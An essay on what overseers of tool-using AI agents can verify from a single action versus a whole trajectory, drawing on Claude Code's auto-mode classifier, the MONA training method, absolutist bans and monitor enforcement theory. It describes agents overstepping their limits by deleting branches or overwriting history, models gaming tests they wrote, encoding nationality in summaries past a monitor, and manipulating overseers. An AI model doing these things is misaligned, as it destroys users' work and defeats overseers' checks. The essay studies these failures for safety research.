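# Which Desirable Properties of an AI Agent Can Be Checked from a Single Action

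## What an overseer can see: actions, trajectories, world states and intent

An AI agent is a language model that acts by using tools. A person gives it a task. The model then makes a tool call, such as a command, software runs the call and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. It repeats this until it stops and reports. These agents write code, edit files, book travel and send messages, often with nobody watching each step.

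People who hand work over in this way want much the same things from an agent as from a contractor: it should be honest, destroy nothing of value, stay within what they asked for, and make a real effort. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives a shorter list in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, its guide to testing agents. That list came from Descript, a maker of video-editing software, and covers all of these except honesty: "don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well".

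How hard it is to tell whether an agent has these properties depends on what the overseer can see. The overseer may be a person who approves commands, a second model that screens them, or a test script that runs when the work is over. It may see only one command or the full log. It may be able to inspect the files themselves, or have some way to learn what the agent believed and wanted. Which of these does each property require, and how much can the overseer tell from a single action?

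### One command, four questions

A user tells a coding agent, "clean up my old branches and tell me what you removed." The user keeps the code in Git, which stores a project's history. A branch is a line of work, stored as a named label on the latest in a chain of saved changes, or commits. The agent runs one command, `git branch -D login-fix search-test`, and reports that it removed two old branches whose work was already in the main branch.

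Did it destroy anything? Did the user allow it? Is the report honest? Did the agent do the job properly?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of a safety feature in the company's coding agent, describes a similar real incident. A user asked the agent to clean up old branches. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, matched their names against a pattern and issued a delete command. The user may have meant only the local copies.

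According to Git's documentation, the option `-d` deletes a branch only if another branch already contains its commits (its upstream branch or, if it has none, the one the user is working on). `-D` deletes the branch regardless. Both also delete the branch's reflog, a record of where the label has pointed. Commits that only the deleted branch held are not lost at once, since a separate log of what the user has worked on may still lead to them. But Git by default drops such entries after 30 days, and its clean-up routine removes objects that nothing refers to once they are two weeks old. Any permanent loss can therefore come weeks after the agent has reported.

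### Four kinds of evidence

An *action* is one step that an agent submits for execution, such as a tool call, a command or a message. The delete command and the closing report are both actions.

A *trajectory* is the ordered record of an agent's actions and what it observed after each, starting with the user's request. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), a paper on agents that quit risky tasks, writes it as τ = (a₁, ω₁, …, a_N, ω_N), where each a is an action and each ω is the observation that follows. Anthropic's testing guide also includes the model's written reasoning, and *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for security tests, includes each step's side effects on the system. The narrower definition is more useful here because it separates what the agent did and saw from what happened and what the agent was thinking.

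The *world state* is the set of facts about the environment before or after an action, whether or not the agent or the overseer has seen them. In an example from Anthropic, an agent says "Your flight has been booked". That statement is part of the trajectory, but whether the airline's database contains a reservation is part of the world state. *Intent* means the beliefs and aims behind an agent's actions.

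A *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts and who can authorise its actions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, uses the word in nearly this sense and distinguishes principals from people whose interests the model should merely take into account. If `search-test` belongs to a colleague, the colleague has an interest in it but is not the agent's principal. A *gate* is a mechanism that allows, blocks or replaces an action before it takes effect.

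### The thing judged and the evidence consulted

Researchers commonly sort checks into "step-level" and "trajectory-level" ones, and the labels can mislead, because they describe the thing a check judges and leave out what it reads in order to judge it. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, define step-level detection as

y_t = f(a_t, H_t, u, T),

where a_t is the action the agent proposes at step t, H_t is every earlier action and observation, u is the user's request and T is the description of the available tools. The verdict y_t concerns one action. The input is everything up to that point. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, train one model for both jobs: it can judge a proposed action in the light of what came before, or grade a finished trajectory. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) calls the safety of long interactions "trajectory-level" and "action-grounded"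 in the same breath, which sounds contradictory until one sees that the first term describes the evidence and the second the thing controlled.

In the strict sense, the verdict of a *single-action check* depends only on the content of the action being checked. For example, Claude Code's auto mode automatically allows calls to a fixed list of tools that cannot modify anything, such as file reads and text searches. Riskier calls go to a classifier, a model that judges one call at a time but also receives the user's messages and the agent's earlier tool calls. Anthropic withholds the tools' outputs and the agent's prose from the classifier so that planted text and the agent's justifications cannot sway its verdict.

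The engineers also tried a version that received only tool calls. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for. This is expected, because without seeing the user's request, it can't distinguish a deletion the user ordered from one the agent chose on its own.

### The two-cases test

The same reasoning works for any property and any evidence. Let x and y be two possible cases, E(x) what the overseer sees in case x, and P(x) whether the property holds there. Then:

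**If E(x) = E(y) but P(x) ≠ P(y), the evidence E does not decide the property P.**

One pair of cases is enough to show that even a skilled overseer can't tell from the command `git branch -D login-fix search-test` alone whether it destroys someone's work. In case x, the main branch already contains everything on both branches, so the command is harmless. In case y, `search-test` holds three weeks of work that exists nowhere else, and the same command destroys it.

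The idea has a long history under other names. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern and Pucella, 2005) sets out the standard version from the logic of knowledge, in which an observer knows a fact only if it holds in every state that would look the same to that observer. Philosophers speak of supervenience, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sums up as "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) applies the idea to people who supervise machines, using the example of a car's warning light for low brake fluid. While the light is off, the driver knows that the fluid has not fallen below the critical level, but not whether it is leaking. If the light may be faulty, the driver cannot be sure of the level either.

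What an overseer can check from a single action depends partly on which cases count as possible. If the agent had typed `-d`, Git would have stopped with an error in case y, so the two cases would no longer differ in the way that matters, and an overseer who knew this could approve the command from its text alone. Moses and Shamo distinguish what an operator reads on the display from the "mental model" of how the system behaves, and the overseer here relies on both. Although destructiveness cannot be checked from a single action in general, it can be for some actions. `git branch --list` destroys nothing in any case, which is why a list of harmless tools can work as a single-action check.

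By this test, a trajectory settles whatever any single action in it settles, because two cases with the same trajectory also have the same actions. It can also settle more. If the agent had first run `git branch --merged`, which lists the branches whose commits the current branch already contains, the output would be in the log and would distinguish x from y. But the world and the agent's intent can differ while the trajectory stays the same. If the agent never checked, the log is identical in both cases, and an overseer would have to inspect the repository to tell them apart.

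Zheng and colleagues use paired cases for a different purpose, to train their guard. They generate safe and unsafe trajectories that share the same history up to the risky step and have different actions from there on, which teaches the guard how the action affects safety in a fixed context. The two-cases test instead holds the evidence fixed and varies the rest. Zheng and colleagues come closer to this test when they add harmless trajectories that use the same tools, so that the guard does not learn to treat a tool's name as a sign of danger.

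"Decidable" here means settled by the available information. A question can be decidable even if a particular program or reviewer cannot carry out the check. Halpern and Pucella write K for what follows from an observer's information and X for what the observer's algorithm works out. The two can differ in practice. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results to its classifier's input, the classifier did worse on its test set of overeager actions, although the extra text cannot have made any question less decidable.

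A check can also be useful without settling anything for certain. Its *miss rate* is the share of violating actions that it lets through, and its *false-block rate* is the share of acceptable actions that it stops. Anthropic's full system missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. Halpern and Pucella point out that a "yes" from a fallible algorithm is only evidence, and that the probability that it is right also depends on how common the thing being detected is. If one call in a thousand were dangerous, then at those rates only about one block in six would stop a dangerous call.

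### The null-action test

Some of the properties people want are prohibitions and some are duties, and a simple question separates them: would an agent that did nothing satisfy the property? Doing nothing, or refusing, is the *null action*. It satisfies every pure prohibition and violates every duty to act. Askell and Carlsmith rely on this in describing the few absolute rules for Claude, such as never helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties. Because these rules only restrict what the model does, it can always obey all of them at once by refusing. The document's other aims do not work like that, and it warns that unhelpfulness is never "trivially 'safe'". (Computer scientists draw a related line between safety properties, which forbid something, and liveness properties, which require that something eventually happen.)

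An agent that ignores the request to clean up branches destroys nothing and exceeds no permission, so it violates neither prohibition. It does fail to make an effort, which makes effort a duty. Honesty involves both a prohibition and a duty. An agent that stays silent tells no lies, but this user asked to hear what the agent removed, so an agent that deletes two branches and says nothing fails that part of the request. The wording of a requirement can also decide which kind it is. "Do not delete the user's work" is a prohibition, but "see to it that the user's work survives" is a duty, which an agent would breach by standing by while a scheduled job wiped the repository.

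A score that measures only whether an agent obeys prohibitions therefore rewards it for doing nothing. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* grades each trajectory separately for safety and helpfulness, so an agent that quits immediately can do well only on safety. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, favours a measure that counts a task only if the agent completes it correctly without breaking a safety rule. It cites an experiment in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents finished fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. This result comes from one study, and the reviewers call for replication.

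### When the check happens

An overseer can check before execution, grade afterwards, or use its verdicts to train the model, and the available evidence differs in each case. Dantas and colleagues divide pre-execution checks into those that examine a complete plan (15 of their 38 studies) and those that examine each action as the agent proposes it (8 studies). A gate that examines each action can read the delete command and the log so far, and could even look up whether `search-test` holds commits found nowhere else, but it can only predict the result.

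Six of the studies grade the agent after it has finished. The grader can then inspect the repository as the agent left it and check the final report against it, but can't save the branch, which is already gone. In training, the verdict on a finished trajectory becomes a reward or a penalty, which changes how the model behaves on later tasks but does nothing for this user's work. Because no action is waiting for approval, the grader can take its time and consult evidence that nobody could have gathered before the command ran.

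### Four views of where the check belongs

Under the action view, the overseer should judge each step on its own content, regardless of why the agent took it, and stop the bad ones. Under the trajectory view, which *AgentCanary* adopts for security testing, the overseer has to judge the whole sequence, because a single call shows neither the decisions that led to it nor the effects that followed. Under the results view, the overseer should judge the state in which the agent leaves the world. This is in line with Anthropic's advice to testers that it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the path it took. Under the intent view, the agent's reason for acting matters most, since the same delete command could come from an overeager helper, an honest mistake about who owned the branch, an instruction that an attacker planted in a file, or a model with aims of its own.

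## The case for judging each action on its own

An overseer who examines each step before it takes effect can stop the delete command while `search-test` still exists, whereas waiting for the finished log or the final state of the repository is too late. This is the most familiar argument for the action view, and those who defend the view as a way to train AI add two more.

One argument for judging each action on its own is that it avoids the problem of credit assignment. A trainer who judges a whole trajectory has to work out which steps deserved the verdict. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding what it does, normally handles this statistically, by making whatever tended to come before a high reward more likely. The other argument is that if later rewards never strengthen earlier steps, training gives the agent no reason to do something now in order to earn an easier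 reward later.

An overseer who judges each action on its own can still consider its consequences. In the strongest version of this view, the overseer thinks about them as hard as possible in advance, while deciding whether the action is a good one.

### Approval in place of goals

In 2014 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed building agents around this idea, and *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) cites his proposal as a forerunner of its own. His approval-directed agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent instead estimates how far each action would advance some outcome, such as winning a game of chess. An approval-directed agent playing chess would make the move its overseer would think best, even if another move were more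 likely to win.

The chess example also shows a drawback, which is that an action goes ahead only if it looks good to both agent and overseer, so the weaker of the two limits how well the agent plays. But Christiano expected failures to be milder. A powerful agent with a slightly wrong goal has reason to pursue it against its designer's wishes and to hide the mismatch. If a bored overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent becomes careless, and the overseer can notice this and start rating properly.

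Such an agent also doesn't pursue a higher score for its own sake. Suppose that action X would put the overseer in a generous mood and raise every rating by 0.2, but the overseer rates action Y 0.1 above X in any mood. An agent that maximises the rating it ends up with takes X, whereas the approval-directed agent takes Y.

The ratings have to reflect what is at stake. Suppose the agent thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, and the agent crosses. To prevent this, the overseer has to rate a fatal crossing far below a needless detour.

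### How MONA works

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a training method called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), which targets multi-step reward hacking. A model hacks its reward when it earns a high score in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. The hack is multi-step when it needs at least two steps, none of which would earn the score alone.

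In ordinary reinforcement learning, training pushes the agent, in each state s_i, towards the action a_i that maximises

r(s_i, a_i) + E[ Σ_{j=i+1…T} γ^(j−i) · r(s_j, a_j) ].

Here r is the reward for one action, the sum runs over all later steps up to the last one, T, and E is the average over what might happen in them. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. MONA pushes the agent towards the action that maximises

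r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_A(s_i, a_i),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The sum over the future has gone, and the overseer's forecast stands in its place.

The agent works through a whole task as usual. The trainer then splits the record into single steps, adds the overseer's approval to the reward for each step, and updates the model as if the task had ended there. The approval must not depend on what actually happened after the action, because later rewards would then influence the update through the approval.

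Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent gains from controlling every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent gains only from controlling the current state and reward. The MONA agent may still try to fool the overseer about the current step. The overseer judges one action at a time, but this is not strictly a single-action check, because the approval r_A depends on the state as well as the action, so the overseer can look at the situation in which the agent is acting.

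### Three experiments

In the two experiments with language models, both training methods used the same feedback. They differed only in whether the reward for the second step also reinforced the first.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short Python problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. The model wrote ten tests for each problem, and a frozen copy of the same model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The model then wrote code and earned a reward based on the share of its own tests that the code passed. *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan's 2025 podcast interview with one of the paper's authors, describes a typical hack in which the model tests only that an empty list gives zero, then writes code that always returns zero. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned the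 higher measured reward, but MONA produced code that did better on tests the model had not written. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to learn anything, so the size of the gain is a poor guide to other settings.

MONA removed the incentive to write easy tests, but the grader may also partly explain why the agents wrote good ones. A trivial test can be correct, and the grader's instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. Lindner told Filan that the grader probably still slightly favored thorough tests. The team did not try a grader without that preference.

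In the second experiment the model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any hint of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A matching decision earned +1 and a mismatch −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Over five runs, MONA's agents scored about 0.4 and the ordinary agents scored higher, even though their penalties from the monitor stayed below 0.002 out of 1. Changing only the nationality on an application sharply lowered the ordinary agents' scores but not those of MONA's agents. The ordinary agents had learned, for instance, to describe the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

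The paper's best evidence for the action view is that training on single steps prevented the hack without anyone detecting it. The monitor failed to detect the hack because it read one summary at a time, and a gloomy summary looks harmless unless the reader knows how the next step will use it.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4×4 grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per step, so it scores higher by blocking the camera and then pushing in both boxes. With a planning horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent did what the designers intended. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures for a neural-network version, taken from data the original team released. Ordinary training ended with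 91.5% hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA ended with 0.0% and 99.9%. Farquhar and colleagues ran that version three times, and the hack appeared in two of the three ordinary runs. MONA also stopped the hacking in an agent that started out always hacking, so it does more than keep agents from discovering the hack.

### Keeping results out of the approval

These successes require approval that does not depend on results. In a further loan experiment, the team scored each summary by having a frozen model make the loan decision from it and checking how that decision turned out. The agent in training could no longer cooperate with its future self, but it learned to cooperate with the frozen model instead, and nationality again influenced the decisions.

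Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how safe they are. One of the safest is for an overseer to ask whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task personally. Predicting how useful the action will be if the agent carries on is somewhat less restrictive. Handing the prediction to a betting market is riskier, because traders may notice the nationality hidden in a summary, expect a high score and bid up the approval without telling anyone why. The least safe method is for the overseer to play out the whole trajectory and score the result, which is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

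In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from a policy that already solved the task perfectly, which real overseers don't have. Heath instead used the difference between the outputs of two classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting hacking. The best resulting agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It was trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the low figure may be mostly due to unfinished training.

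MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit inside one step. In the coding experiment, a model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. A chatbot can likewise flatter its user in a single reply. Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough to judge accurately, and for a very capable agent they might have to be very small.

### Does the overseer get the hard part?

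In 2020, before MONA, the researcher Richard Ngo criticised this family of methods, mainly for leaving the hardest part of the job to the overseer. Training a Go program on results only requires recognising who won, while training it on approval requires knowing how good each move is. Farquhar and colleagues concede the point, also using Go as their example. They say MONA would probably never have found "Move 37", a move by DeepMind's program AlphaGo that baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant.

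Ngo also doubts that the gain in safety is real. Take any approval function M(s, a), and give an ordinary agent the reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Moving the last term to the other side gives M = R + γ · max M, which is the equation that defines the long-run value of an action under the reward R. The ordinary agent and the myopic one therefore have the same best policy. If planning far ahead helps one of them to find it, planning helps the other too, and short-sighted training need not produce short-sighted thinking.

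Ngo also gives an example of manipulation, which Filan put to Lindner. An AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the overseer judges each paragraph by imagining the book it will lead to. If that book contains propaganda that wins the overseer over, they will rate the opening paragraph more highly because it leads to that book. Ngo argues that forecasts detailed enough to train a capable agent will also reward this manipulation, and that forecasts vague enough to avoid the problem won't produce a capable agent.

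Lindner grants that a manipulative policy can be optimal under MONA, but argues that training is unlikely to find one. Training moves a model in small steps towards whatever the overseer currently rates higher, and the first actions in a manipulative plan tend to look odd and rate lower than sensible ones. Filan answered with the example of an AI that makes chemicals and happens on one that leaves the overseer slightly woozy and well disposed. If the overseer foresees giving a thumbs-up later and takes this as a reason to give one now, every move towards a stronger drug earns approval. Lindner's only answer was that in this example the result influences the approval. They agreed that the danger lies with an overseer who can foresee that an outcome will look good but not how the agent will bring it about.

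The equation has less force than it first appears to, because the reward R is built from M. Anyone who can write down R has already done the forecasting, and ordinary training would have to repeat the credit assignment that M had settled. A second argument is that a small error in a reward for outcomes can make an absurd outcome score highest. In one racing game, a boat learned to circle for points and never finish. A person rating each turn of the wheel would probably not have approved of the circling. How far this extends is uncertain, since in Camera Dropbox very noisy approval led to more hacking than no approval at all.

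The two sides disagree less than they seem to about how much performance is lost by judging each action on its own. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the score an expert could expect by taking over after the action, the trained agent scores at least as well as the expert. Lindner expects agents to do better than that in practice, because people can recognise a good research proposal that they would never have thought of. Still, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacks people could mostly detect and patch. Ngo seems right that somebody has to forecast the consequences of each action, and experiments with two steps or a grid of sixteen squares are little guide to how well anyone could do that for a week of software engineering.

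### Prohibitions that no benefit can outweigh

For a few kinds of action, the overseer may not need a forecast. Barrington (2023) argues in *Absolutist AI* for training AI systems never to do certain things, however much good would come of them. Barrington reasons that if a system concludes that it should kill millions of people, either it has found a case in which its makers would want that, or it has the wrong aims. The second is far more likely, so a well-drafted ban should improve the system's behaviour.

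Risk makes it hard to frame a ban on killing. A ban on any act that might kill would forbid driving to the supermarket, while a ban on only those acts that are certain to kill would permit near-certain killing. To solve this, Barrington gives each act an expected "deontic weight", which is the seriousness of the duties it might breach multiplied by the probability of breaching them, and rounds this to the nearest multiple of some number n. The agent compares the rounded weights first and uses the expected value of the results only to choose between acts that tie. The weight of driving to the supermarket rounds to zero, so the benefits of the trip can justify it.

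Training on this rule differs sharply from training on results. If a painkiller cures a headache but has a 50% chance of killing the patient, an agent trained on results learns from the deaths not to prescribe it. Barrington would punish the agent for prescribing it even when the patient recovers, because the risk was unacceptable when the agent took it. Barrington also suggests pairing a maximiser that proposes actions with a "vetoer" that refuses to carry out the unacceptably risky ones.

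Barrington's own examples suggest that such a gate could not work from the action alone. In one, an agent points a revolver at someone, and one of the gun's hundred chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, pulling the trigger kills her but saves many others; if not, it only frightens her. If a 1% risk is small enough to round down to zero, the agent should pull the trigger. But if the agent knew which chamber was next, it should refuse, whether or not that chamber was loaded. Whether the agent may pull the trigger therefore depends on what it knows.

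An agent could also split one forbidden act into a hundred acts that each carry a 1% risk of killing someone. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one death is about 63%, yet each act might pass. Barrington proposes rounding risks more finely when the agent has already taken some, which requires a record of its earlier actions.

Barrington has to allow for dilemmas in which every option breaches a duty. The hard constraints in Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude can never conflict in this way, because a refusal satisfies them all at once. A rule that Claude must prevent others from building weapons of mass destruction would lack this advantage, since refusal could breach it. Such a rule might also seem to justify drastic measures.

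In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, the philosopher D'Alessandro warns that following moral rules does not guarantee that an AI is safe. An AI could follow a respectable moral theory faithfully and still endanger humanity, although many people assume that deontological theories, which are built on duties and prohibitions, would make it safe. An abusive chatbot that can reach only a few thick-skinned researchers, meanwhile, is safe even though it behaves badly. Where safety and moral behavior conflict and the possible harm is catastrophic, D'Alessandro would put safety first, partly because safety measures, unlike extinction, are usually reversible.

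His objection applies mainly to an AI that uses a moral theory to evaluate nearly everything it might do, and he examines moderate, contractualist and non-aggregative theories. It applies less to a short list of absolute bans chosen for safety, but it still applies to some extent, because somebody has to choose and word the bans. Barrington gives the example of a system that is forbidden to kill people and so makes their lives wretched enough that they kill themselves.

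### A deployed test: Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code originally asked its users to approve each command or file change, and they accepted 93% of the requests. In auto mode, software makes most of these decisions. It allows the read-only tools on a fixed list, as well as edits to files inside the project, which the user can review later through version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other calls go to the classifier, which reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls.

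The classifier applies more than twenty default rules against actions such as destroying or leaking data, weakening security and bypassing review. It treats whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If the agent chains several commands, the classifier treats the whole chain as one action, and if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier judges what the script does.

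The classifier works in two stages. In stage 1 it gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. In stage 2 it reconsiders only the calls it has flagged, this time reasoning in writing before it decides. Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| | Ordinary calls blocked (of 10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
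| Stage 1 alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, and even at a low rate, misses add up over a long session. Subtracting the table's figures shows that about three in five misses were actions that stage 1 flagged and stage 2 then released.

Anthropic's review of the misses suggests why. In most of those it examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. In one, a user had said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier took this as permission to force an overwrite of the project's history. In others, the user had approved something similar earlier. The version that read only tool calls could not make this mistake because it had no evidence of consent to misread, but for the same reason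 it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. It could often detect danger from the command alone, but not whether the user wanted the command run.

Wrongly blocking an action does limited damage. The agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer way, and it usually finds one. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user.

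In one study, the classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than people reading them did. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a prepared environment. Partway through, the organisers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed, and 110 got past both. Testers also refused fewer of the commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests.

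These figures come from the company that sells the product. The testers were not protecting their own code, and the planted commands were obviously dangerous, so the study measures alertness to obvious danger and barely tests the consent problem behind most of the March misses. It is persuasive as a comparison with what people do when software asks them the same question all day. Anthropic itself still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

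Its other evidence is more mixed. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their mode, so the gap may partly reflect differences in how they work. In tests by the firm Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through planted instructions succeeded with auto mode on. But only 0.09% of attempts on average succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without a gate, so the gate could have made little difference.

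A trial with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gives better evidence of what information a gate needs. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12% of them. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the miss rate fell to 7%, and the improvement held on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The main change was to give the classifier more information about the surroundings, such as whether a repository is public and what state it is in. The command `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes, looks the same whether it would delete nothing or a week's work. The classifier now receives the repository's current status before it evaluates such a command, and it checks where a push will send the code before allowing it.

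## The case for judging the whole trajectory

Claude Code's classifier can judge `git reset --hard` well once it receives the state of the repository, because the judgment depends only on what is true when the command runs. But many rules concern order, totals or repetition, such as asking before deleting anything, keeping spending under a limit, or stopping after three wrong passwords. An agent can break one of these rules through a series of actions that would each be acceptable alone, so on the trajectory view the overseer has to judge the series.

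### A cap on daily transfers

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers but caps transfers to any one recipient at 1,000 euros a day. On Monday the agent sends one supplier 400, 350, and 200 euros, in that order, then proposes to send another 100. Each amount is below the cap, but the last would bring the day's total to 1,050.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a theoretical study of gates for AI agents, uses a cap of this kind as a running example and enforces it with a counter. The gate stores one number for each recipient k and day w, starting at zero. When the agent proposes to transfer an amount v, the gate allows it only if

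spent(k, w) + v ≤ 1,000,

and then adds v to the stored number.

| Proposed transfer | Total before | Total if allowed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 400 | allow |
| 350 | 400 | 750 | allow |
| 200 | 750 | 950 | allow |
| 100 | 950 | 1,050 | block |

By the two-cases test, the text of the last transfer is not enough to show whether it breaks the rule. Sending this supplier 100 is fine as the first payment of the day but breaks the rule after 950 has been sent. Limiting the size of each transfer would not help much. A limit of 1,000 would let all four through, and a limit low enough to prevent every breach would have to shrink as the number of possible transfers grew. Which transfer breaks the rule also depends on their order. If the agent had sent the 100 before the 200, the counter would have blocked the 200 instead.

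A defender of the action view can correctly reply that a gate given the running total again judges each transfer as a single action, as in the step-level detection that Mou and colleagues define. The remaining disagreement is about how much of the past the gate needs. Here it needs one number, but that number has to be right. A supplier with two accounts has two counters, so neither shows the supplier's full total. The date has to come from a clock that the agent cannot change, and several agents working for the same company would have to share their totals.

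The same command can be acceptable at one point in a trajectory and unacceptable later, depending on what the agent did in between. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) give an example in their paper on *Tether*, a monitoring system developed largely at Google DeepMind. An agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside website, copies a confidential inventory into the report file, and then issues the same upload command again. The monitor should allow the first upload and refuse the second. Tether labels every file, for example as "public" or "sensitive", and passes the label on whenever data moves, so the report is labelled sensitive by the second upload. Because the label summarises the relevant history, the monitor does not have to reread the log.

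### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists have studied since long before AI agents which rules about a sequence of actions a monitor can enforce. They start from a distinction that Leslie Lamport drew in 1977. A safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens. The word is a technical one here and has no necessary connection with danger. What matters is that any run that violates the property does so at some definite point, after which nothing can put it right. If P(σ) means that the run σ satisfies the property, then P is a safety property when, for every run σ,

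¬P(σ) ⇒ there is a finite beginning σ′ of σ such that ¬P(τ) for every run τ that starts with σ′.

The transfer cap fits this definition because once the agent has sent 1,050 euros in a day, no later action can bring that day's total back under 1,000.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the idea a formal definition, which amounts to this:

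for every finite run σ, there is a run τ that starts with σ and satisfies P.

"The agent eventually pays the invoice" is a liveness property. No finite log can prove a violation, because the agent could still pay later. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of single runs is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, "pay the invoice without exceeding the cap" combines the safety property of never exceeding the cap with the liveness property of eventually paying.

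Adding a deadline turns a liveness property, such as "reply eventually", into a safety property, such as "reply within an hour", because a missed deadline cannot be undone. The distinction between liveness and safety therefore does not quite match the null-action test, because an agent that does nothing breaks the one-hour rule even though that rule is technically a safety property.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting

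In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider examined monitors that follow a program step by step and stop it when its next step would break the policy. Firewalls and most operating system access controls work roughly this way. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

The proof starts from the fact that the monitor observes only the current run, so the policy must be one that each run satisfies or breaks by itself. The monitor also has no information about future steps, so it must prevent a run from reaching any point at which it would be unacceptable if it ended there. This holds even if later steps would have repaired the run, because the program might stop before taking them. Finally, the monitor always rejects a run after a finite number of steps. Any policy that meets these conditions is a safety property.

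One of Schneider's examples is a policy that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in a state that permits everything, and the first file read moves it to a second state that permits everything except sending. It only has to record whether a read has happened, but its designer has to identify every way the program could send a message, including obscure ones.

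In another example, a customer has paid a shop for goods. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything other than deliver them, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can do nothing. Similarly, a gate that can only halt an AI agent can enforce prohibitions but cannot make the agent do its work.

Even some safety properties are unenforceable. Schneider describes a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a shared resource. A monitor can stop the program but not the clock, so the wait can still exceed the limit. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program.

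*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) turned this observation into an exact condition. The paper separates events that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as clock ticks. A monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation becomes irreparable at an event the monitor can prevent. For example, it can enforce "no login for three minutes after a failed attempt" because it can refuse the login, even though it can't prevent the failed attempt or the passing of time. It can't enforce "deliver within three minutes of each request", because a clock tick completes the violation.

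For an AI agent, incoming emails, price changes and the actions of colleagues are also events that a gate can observe but not stop. A gate can enforce "never buy above 50 euros" by refusing the purchase, but it cannot enforce "never be holding an open order when the price passes 50", because the price may pass 50 after the agent has placed the order.

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), add that stopping a program can itself break a rule. A monitor that can only stop programs cannot enforce a rule that a program must perform some action before it ends, such as a rule that an agent must write a handover note before it stops.

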